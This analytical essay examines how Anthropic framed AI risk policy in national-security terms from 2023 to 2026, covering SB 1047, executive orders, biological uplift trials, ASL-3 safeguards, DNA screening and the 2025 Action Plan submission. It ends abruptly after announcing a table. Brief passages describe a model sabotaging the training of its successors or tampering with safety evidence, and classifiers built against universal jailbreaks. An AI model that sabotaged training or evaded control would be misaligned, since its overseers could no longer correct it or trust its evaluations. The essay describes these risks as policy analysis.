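# Anthropic's use of national security arguments for AI risk policy in the United States, 2023 to 2026

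## What Anthropic wanted regulated before 2025, and how to tell a risk rule from a competition measure

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Since 2023 it has warned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could contribute to mass death or very large damage, and it has pressed governments to act. In Washington it has made much of this case in terms of national security. This framing presents AI risk as a threat to the state from weapons, foreign adversaries or theft, which makes security agencies and security law the natural response. A government that accepts the argument can legally require American developers to assess, disclose or reduce the risks of their own models, or it can leave those developers alone and concentrate on keeping the United States ahead of China, for instance by limiting sales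 of advanced chips.

### A safety company that sells frontier models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left the AI developer OpenAI in December 2020. According to Contrary Research, 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, including his sister Daniela. The founders made it a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. According to incorporation papers quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company's purpose in 2021 was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions say "for the long term benefit of humanity".

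Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. Its initial public offering that November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought its governance structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. Anthropic's commercial interests matter when reading its policy requests, because rules on frontier developers would cost it money, whereas limits on Chinese developers fall on its competitors.

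### The risks, and where a foreign adversary comes in

In the *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) named four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Automated research is listed mainly because AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could make the other dangers arrive sooner. In 2024, the company was already writing about misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and about "accidental or autonomous behavior" by AI systems.

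The risks differ a good deal in who would do the harm. The most useful guide here is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that the company adopted in September 2023 and has revised many times. Its basic idea is that if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, stronger safeguards must follow.

For biological weapons, the lower threshold in the April 2026 version covers models that could help individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. A higher threshold covers models that could help better-resourced teams with expert backing cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). But the danger does not depend on a foreign government,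 because a domestic terrorist could also use a model to make a weapon.

The same is largely true of cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which explains the company's 2026 proposal, reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Either a hostile state or a criminal gang could use flaws like these to attack hospitals or the energy grid.

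Loss of control does not require a human adversary, because the danger comes from the developer's own model. The scaling policy describes sabotage inside a leading AI company, where a model with wide access could manipulate how developers train its successors or tamper with the evidence they use to judge its safety.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves great-power rivalry most directly. It covers AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one possible result. For AI at that level, it recommends that developers be able to show that even users backed by the strongest states could not do catastrophic harm with their models. It also recommends safeguards against the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, and against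 models that have acquired dangerous goals in training.

The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is relevant to every risk on the list and fits the language of national security best. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards, and states are the most capable thieves. Anthropic's policy calls for defences against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Under the policy, developers inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. The policy does not distinguish between attackers by nationality, so by its reasoning a Chinese laboratory under credible safety rules would be less of a concern than an American one under none.

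### "The case for targeted regulation"

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Anthropic first said it would support the bill if it was amended. An Assembly committee then adopted many of the amendments Anthropic wanted and left out many others. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

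Anthropic gave its fullest pre-2025 account of what it wanted a few weeks later, in an October 2024 post titled *The case for targeted regulation*. The post called on governments to act within eighteen months, or by about April 2026. Anthropic urged speed because of a forecast it had made about a year earlier, that within two to three years frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It now thought those risks were substantially closer.

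Anthropic's case for acting in 2024 rested on how quickly models were improving, and its evidence was mostly about general ability. On SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, the best score it cited had risen from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Neither test measures whether a model helps anyone build a weapon. On that question, Anthropic acknowledged that the advantage a frontier model gave over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly.

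Anthropic wanted the law to do three things:

- Make companies publish policies like its own scaling policy, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and provide some means of checking that the statements are accurate.
- Give companies a reason to make those policies good ones, since a company could otherwise comply by announcing very weak safeguards. Regulators might, for example, name the threats that a policy must address and leave the details to the company. Anthropic was unsure which mechanism would work best.
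- Keep the rules simple and narrow, so that preventing catastrophes would not become associated with burdensome or illogical regulation.

Anthropic did not ask for a licensing system or for a power to stop a release. Amodei explained why in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements of little value could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort.

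Anthropic first asked Congress for regulation. It argued that a federal law would be uniform and could draw on the government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. Such a law could also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. But the company doubted that Congress would move fast enough, so it wanted to try several routes at once, with state laws as the backstop.

National security has only a supporting role in Anthropic's October 2024 post on regulating catastrophic risk, where it provides examples of harm and a reason to prefer federal law. Foreign competition comes up chiefly in the objection that regulation would weaken the United States against its geopolitical adversaries. Anthropic replied that the burden would be small, that safety research often has useful spillovers for AI in general, and that better security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a company's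 technology. Anthropic did not propose limits on chip sales in the post. Amodei's essay gives a somewhat different but compatible picture of those years, listing export controls on chips beside transparency laws among the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates had been promoting.

### January 2025

When Anthropic published that post, one federal duty of roughly the kind it wanted already existed. In October 2023 President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI that drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies had to describe how they protected their model weights and share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether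 a model made biological weapons easier to obtain and whether it could replicate itself. They did not have to reduce any risk or wait for approval. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The AI order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled. The new order's opening statement of purpose criticised diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

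Three days later, the Trump administration issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, suspend or rescind anything that hindered that aim, and produce an action plan within 180 days. The only fault in AI systems it mentioned was ideological bias.

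The statement of federal policy no longer mentioned safety but still included national security, which left that as the one obvious piece of common ground for a company that wanted rules on catastrophic risk. When the White House invited suggestions for its plan, Anthropic replied in March 2025 with a list that began with government testing of models for national security risks, followed by tighter export controls on chips.

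### Four questions for each measure

Testing and chip controls can both be called security measures, and a government can adopt either without the other. Four questions help tell such measures apart.

Measures differ in whether they bind American AI developers, foreign buyers of American technology, or only the government's own agencies. An order that requires an agency to write a report can be valuable, but it doesn't require developers to do anything.

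Policy measures differ in legal force. A statute with penalties lasts until a legislature changes it. An executive order directs agencies and reaches private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. The next president can revoke it, as happened to the Biden order. A voluntary agreement lasts as long as both sides wish. A document's title alone may not show how binding its terms are. The AI order that Trump signed in June 2026 is an executive order, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its oversight of advanced models as voluntary, with no licence or clearance required before release.

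To tell a risk rule from a competition measure, it helps to identify the specific hazard the rule addresses, because "AI risk" is too broad. A rule about weapons may do nothing about loss of control, and a rule against stealing model weights does nothing about how paying customers use the model.

The way to tell a risk rule from a competition measure is to ask whether it would still make sense if China had no AI industry. If it wouldn't, the measure is about competition, even if it is called something else.

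A binding risk rule is a legal duty, with penalties, on AI developers to assess, disclose or reduce catastrophic risks from their own models, and it must also pass the test about China. A competition measure mainly aims to keep the United States ahead of China. The table compares a ban on selling an advanced chip to China with a duty to test a model before release, in roughly the form Anthropic proposed in 2026.

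| Question | Ban on selling a chip to China | Duty to test a model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The American chip seller and, through it, Chinese buyers | Developers of the largest models, Anthropic included |
| What legal force has it? | Full force under export control law, with penalties | Full force, with penalties, if a legislature enacts it |
| Which hazard does it address? | Chinese military and economic power gained through AI | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research |
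| Would it make sense without a Chinese AI industry? | Hardly | Yes |

Both columns describe binding law, so legal force alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in who has to act and why. A government could enforce chip controls strictly and still let every American developer release an untested model. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to test for all four risks and publish a summary if they train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines for failing to test would rise with their worldwide revenue. The risks from the student with a biology degree and the model that sabotages its successor justify such tests regardless of what China does.

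Amodei makes much the same distinction in his 2026 essay. He discusses mandatory tests under public safety, with aviation regulation as the model. He covers chip controls four sections later, where he discusses how democracies can keep their lead.

The question about China tests a measure's purpose and does not settle what the measure achieves. A chip ban might lower catastrophic risk if it slows developers who take fewer precautions, or if, as some of its supporters argue, a longer lead buys time for safety work. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights, which passes all four questions because criminals and states other than China steal too. The framework would also set up channels for reporting distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. This proposal is harder to classify. A distilled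 copy may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety concern, but it is also a cheaper rival to a product that Anthropic sells. The answer depends on which of these two problems the rule is meant to solve.

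## Biological weapons: from Senate testimony to safeguards and screening

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out large-scale biological attacks. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Existing systems raised problems such as bias and breaches of privacy. Within two to three years, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for mass destruction, especially in biology. Further ahead, more autonomous systems might become hard to control and even threaten humanity as a whole.

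Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on risks two to three years away. He thought the long-term dangers were "at least potentially real" but too abstract for policymakers to address directly, and he suggested working on more imminent risks that would "serve as practice for them". For Anthropic, biological weapons were therefore both a danger in their own right and a way to build rules that might later help with loss of control.

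His evidence came from a six-month study Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google, and the study tested whether AI models could supply it. The models of 2023 could do so for some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this finding that models might soon supply all the missing steps. His testimony gave no test design or scores, so the public could not check the forecast, which came from a company that sold the technology. He offered senators private briefings and said that the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting.

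Amodei proposed securing the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on developers' servers. He also wanted new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, much as cars and aeroplanes do. The tests would first address weapons risks, but they could also measure whether a system was able to escape human control. Because the science of testing was young, he asked for public money to develop it and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, oversee the process.

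The compulsory pre-release tests Amodei proposed in 2023 went further than anything in Anthropic's October 2024 post. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He paired the tests with supply-chain controls, a competition measure that he said would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

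### A familiar kind of threat

In his spoken remarks at the hearing, Amodei called the prospect of AI-assisted biological attacks a "grave threat to U.S. national security", according to Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described concern from both Democrats and Republicans. Senators could share this concern without believing anything unusual about AI, because biological weapons already exist, terrorists and hostile states are familiar enemies, and the government already employs people to stop them. Loss of control, by contrast, involves no attacker, and in 2023 no agency had the job of preventing it.

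In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic later explained why it put biology first. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack, so lack of knowledge makes up a larger share of the obstacles that remain. Terrorist groups had been quick to adopt encrypted messaging, cryptocurrencies and social media, and Anthropic expected them to try AI too. It still classed biorisk as a low-probability, high-impact risk and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the danger.

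Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where an existing agency had an obvious role. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024 to evaluate Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic runs no such evaluations of its own, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's testing. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, which the two use to develop safeguards. This division of labour is sensible because a private company should not hold the information needed to test a model thoroughly for nuclear secrets. But Anthropic does not publish the results, and the partnership places no obligations on other developers.

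### What Anthropic measured

By 2025, Anthropic had evidence beyond extrapolation, mainly from uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without one. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

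Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, covers two trials, one with Anthropic employees and one with outside participants. Participants had 12 hours over two days. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate dangerous capability. It also calculated that a fivefold uplift in realistic conditions would add significant risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of eight to ten people.

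| Model and participants | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | about 2.1 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | about 2.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

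Claude clearly helped people write better plans, but every plan from every group had critical failures. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still "sufficiently far away" from its threshold, but saw a substantial probability that the next model would need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic (2025) gave the White House a shorter account in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. It wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes had confirmed this. The submission was right that the model's capabilities had improved, and a footnote cited the system card. But the passage gave no figures, and did not mention that every plan had failed or that Anthropic had judged its ordinary safeguards sufficient.

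The same submission described a test of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. The submission did not give the number of questions or compare R1 with other models. Anthropic also conceded that R1 had no capabilities that directly mattered for national security. So the test measured whether R1 would refuse, and the answers R1 gave may not have been very useful to an attacker.

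A failure to refuse still matters in a model that people can download, because its developer cannot recall the copies or add safeguards to them later. If a much more capable model were released the same way, anyone could use it. The same concern applies to American open models, so Anthropic asked that the government be able to test models "foreign or domestic". But its only worked example was a Chinese model, and it cited the growth of China's AI efforts as another reason for testing.

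### The ASL-3 safeguards

Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 threshold, but too close to it for Anthropic to be sure. Its other test results were mixed. The model passed the 80% mark, which Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability, on one of two long virology tasks but not the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well under the 27 that would have caused concern. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

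Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards that its scaling policy required at the lower of its thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out the need and wanted practice in running them before they became essential.

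The most important safeguard is a set of separate AI models, called classifiers, that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful answers. At first these covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get around a model's defences. It paid outside researchers to look for such jailbreaks and monitored conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers had missed. Vetted organisations with legitimate research needs could get exemptions.

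The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated for its most capable model also strengthened the protection of model weights. The company limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. These measures targeted thieves other than states and were not meant to withstand the strongest of the foreign adversaries that Anthropic was warning Washington about.

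No law required these protections, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic cited ASL-3 in its lobbying as evidence that strong safeguards need not slow innovation. The company has since made such protections routine for its newer models. Its Transparency Hub lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, as having the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

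### How much the trials prove

Soon after Opus 4's release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the biological testing of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They found Anthropic's reporting the most thorough of the eight but still too opaque to judge. Anthropic had not published the rubric or explained where its thresholds came from. The thresholds were also puzzling, because a fivefold uplift over the control group's 25% would mean a score of 125%, and the system card did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

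The figures are also less precise than they look, because the groups were small and the results depended on the grading rubric. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of roughly 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Deloitte put it at 1.53 times after updating its rubric. That change in grading moved the result by more than the gap between Opus 4's score and the 2.8 threshold. On the updated rubric, Opus 4's uplift is much larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and that comparison is probably more informative than either model's distance from a fixed threshold.

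A more fundamental objection is that someone who can write a plan may still be unable to make a weapon. Sceptics point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and struggle to put into words, and to equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Text-based trials barely test either. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of hands-on skill, but agreed that only physical experiments could settle the question.

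In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people did basic, harmless laboratory tasks, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than sceptics believe. But the trial was too small and its tasks too simple to show much in either direction. In September 2025, Anthropic was helping to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also acknowledged that a 2023 experiment by other researchers, designed much like its own planning trials, had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but said that models had improved a great deal since.

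An AI company could gain politically from making its product sound powerful enough to interest security agencies. Ho and Berg worried about the opposite, that developers might test too little or understate their findings to avoid costly safeguards. Both incentives are reasons to prefer independent testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with a trial of this kind, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

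Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests could not rule the danger out. This seems right. Nearly two years into the two-to-three-year window of Amodei's 2023 forecast, Claude was far more useful than the models he had described, but it had not supplied "all the missing pieces", since every plan still contained a fatal error. Evidence of this quality is a good reason to require developers to test their models and let outsiders check the results, but it would be a weak basis for banning any particular model.

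### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with a perfect plan for a biological weapon would still need materials. Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and newer benchtop machines let them make it in their own laboratories. In screening, the supplier checks the requested sequence against known dangers and verifies the customer's identity. This works whether a would-be attacker learned from an AI model, a textbook or a university course. AI models might one day help people evade screening, so Anthropic used a test of this from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. None of the Claude models it tested in May 2025 completed the task.

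Anthropic welcomed two biosecurity measures in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan backed evaluations of frontier models for national security risks by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA. Developers take part in CAISI's tests by agreement, whereas screening is now backed by penalties.

The idea is much older than Anthropic's campaign. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal guidance back to 2010, when it was a voluntary "best practice". President Biden's 2023 AI order led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, describes the framework as a condition of federal funding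 for life-science research. Recipients had to buy from suppliers that screened.

In May 2025, after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new version was to make screening practical and verifiable, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker*. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent OSTP a letter asking whether a new framework existed.

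The White House finally issued one on 5 November 2026. The best account of its legal effect is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week later by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It has these main provisions:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
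- To be certified, suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that NIST has checked. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for eight years or more.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

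These duties fall on laboratories and, through them, on DNA suppliers, but not on AI developers. A company could release a model that gives excellent advice on biological weapons without breaching the policy. Screening is not a competition measure, because it would make just as much sense if China had no AI industry. It is also not a binding risk rule, because it applies to a later step on the way to a weapon.

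The policy's reach is limited even among biologists, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from suppliers that do not screen. A later administration could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes experts who nevertheless saw real progress. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money it needed. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the minimum length for screening left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only new machines, while many older ones remain in use.

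It would be hard to show that Anthropic's warnings produced this policy. Its immediate legal basis is an order on biological research that Trump signed two months before the Action Plan, and screening had advocates long before Claude existed. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and biosecurity incidents. The AI argument did play a part, since the first federal requirement grew out of Biden's AI order. Anthropic probably added weight to a proposal that security officials and DNA companies already liked.

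Screening differs from duties on AI developers in that it has industry support. DNA suppliers that screen orders have had to compete with firms that don't, so a rule for everyone protects their business. According to NTI, major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House have sponsors from both parties, but neither had become law as of NTI's November 2026 account.

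### Anthropic's wider plan for biological defence

Anthropic had already asked for broader screening. In Part 2 of its June 2026 framework, which covers measures to make society harder to attack, Anthropic proposed that all gene synthesis providers and makers of benchtop machines screen requested sequences and verify any customer who asks for a dangerous one. The proposal would apply regardless of who funds the customer's research.

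The framework would also extend enforceable safety standards to privately funded laboratories and require vetting of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. It would expand intelligence and police work against anyone seeking biological weapons, including states. In the framework, AI developers are mainly partners who would share information about threats with the government and one another under legal protections, including antitrust exemptions.

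Anthropic also proposes measures for when prevention fails. It wants monitoring systems that can detect an outbreak without searching for a specific pathogen, and laboratories that can quickly trace an attack to its source. Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, improve the air in places such as hospitals and schools, and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. They would also maintain factories that can quickly switch to making new vaccines and treatments. After any major biological incident, a binding review would set legal deadlines for fixing what had gone wrong.

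Much of this would be worthwhile without AI, as Anthropic argues, because natural epidemics call for the same defences. That makes the programme easier to support and shifts most of the cost to public budgets. Anthropic presents it as a complement to testing frontier models, which it calls the "upstream end" of the same defence. The United States has so far acted mainly downstream, and its November 2026 policy covers only the part of Anthropic's screening proposal that can be imposed through federal research funding.

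## The March 2025 submission and the AI Action Plan

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ten pages of suggestions for the AI Action Plan. It based its argument on a forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. Trump would still be in office, so the company urged his officials to prepare "ambitious policy responses". Most of its requests were for work by federal agencies.

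### The six recommendations

Anthropic first wanted the government to learn to test AI models for national security risks. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and other developers. It proposed that NIST, the institute's parent agency, develop the tests in consultation with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It said the government would also need specialist staff and classified computers.

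Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces them. It also recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights", but did not specify which ones. These restrictions would bind American AI developers.

The longest list of requests concerns security at AI laboratories. Anthropic argued that a country that stole a single frontier model would get the benefit of chips it could not legally buy. The company therefore asked for threat information sharing between laboratories and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and NIST standards for protecting the data centres that train and run models.

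Anthropic projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power. It proposed building 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the AI industry by that year, helped by faster permits and the use of federal property. It also argued that a power shortage would be a security risk, because developers might build abroad, where foreign governments could steal their model weights or disrupt their systems.

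Anthropic also wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to those tasks. This would enlarge the market for Anthropic's products. The last recommendation was to monitor AI's economic effects. The Census Bureau would add questions about AI use to its surveys, and the White House would work with Congress to examine how AI might change the tax base.

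Under these six headings, Anthropic set out thirty specific requests as bullet points. They differ in who would have to act:

- Federal agencies and the White House would carry out twenty-six of them.
- Three would bind chip sellers or foreign governments, through limits on chip sales and agreements against smuggling.
- One would reach AI developers, through security conditions in federal contracts. A developer could avoid these by not selling to the government.

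None of the thirty requests would create a binding risk rule. They do not include the restrictions on exporting model weights, which would impose a legal duty on developers. Anthropic put those restrictions under a heading about widening "the U.S. AI lead", which makes them mainly a competition measure.

### The sentence on compulsory testing

Only one sentence in the submission is about legally requiring developers to examine the risks of their own models. Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence of "critical national security risks", developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. It added that the government must first be able to produce and weigh that evidence.

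Anthropic did not explain how much evidence would be enough, who would judge it or by when. The duty would cover only testing, so a developer could still release a model that did badly. It would also cover only risks to national security, and officials could decide that loss of control was not one. None of the four bullet points on testing repeats the idea, so an official who read only the list of requests would have missed it.

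This was a weaker position than Anthropic had taken before. In 2023, Amodei had asked senators to require tests before release. In October 2024, the company had urged governments to act within eighteen months. When it wrote to the White House, about thirteen of those months remained, but it did not mention a deadline.

There is a reasonable case for building capacity first. A duty to test is only useful if good tests exist, and in 2025 the government had few people who could write them. The White House had also just revoked an order that made developers report their test results, so a direct request for a new duty would probably have failed. But if powerful AI might arrive within two years, a government that first builds capacity, then gathers evidence and only then debates a rule could easily finish too late, a problem Anthropic did not address.

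Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, observed that government testing would not change much for Anthropic. The company had already let American and British officials test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI had agreed to similar testing. A legal requirement would still have extended testing to developers that had not volunteered.

### Loss of control and disclosure

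Loss of control barely features in the submission. It comes up in the last of eight requests on laboratory security, where Anthropic asked the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what might be necessary for "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with a good deal of independence. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the document.

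A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, was disappointed by Anthropic's announcement of its recommendations. The reader thought they were all about misuse and beating China, with "nothing about accident/systematic risks". The reader argued that AI could do harm even if nobody meant it to, so companies might have to change what they build as well as test it afterwards, and compared this to putting seatbelts in cars and perhaps setting a speed limit.

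The same reader guessed that "national security" testing might in practice allow some work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. This is plausible, because a government team that can test a model for weapons knowledge could also test whether it evades control. But Anthropic did not ask for such tests or point out the connection to officials.

On disclosure, Anthropic asked the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models, which it hoped would lead to a common standard. It no longer called for the publication requirement it had wanted in October 2024. In the submission's conclusion, Anthropic presented the plan as a chance to ensure that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries".

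### What OpenAI and a think tank asked for

OpenAI answered the same invitation a week later. In its submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that developers work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed.

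Lehane based much of this on competition with China. He argued that state laws give Chinese companies an advantage, because states can enforce those laws more easily against American companies. He also called the freedom to train AI on copyrighted works a matter of national security. OpenAI's submission thus used national security to argue for fewer rules on the company itself, whereas Anthropic did not ask for relief from state laws or for liability protection.

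The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, wanted firmer conditions on AI companies. Institute for Progress (2025) proposed special zones where the government would speed up construction of data centres of at least five gigawatts. In exchange, companies would have to protect their systems against hackers backed by foreign states. The think tank reasoned that developers were racing one another, so any company that spent enough on security risked falling behind, and that a condition on all of them would remove this disadvantage.

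The think tank also wanted a large research programme on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and compared the programme's ambition to that of the Human Genome Project. Anthropic does interpretability research itself but did not ask the government to fund any. Neither OpenAI nor the think tank proposed mandatory testing.

### What the plan adopted

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July. It describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and recommends actions for federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, the White House plan applies primarily to the government rather than the private sector.

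The table compares the plan with Anthropic's main requests and shows whether the other two submissions asked for something similar.

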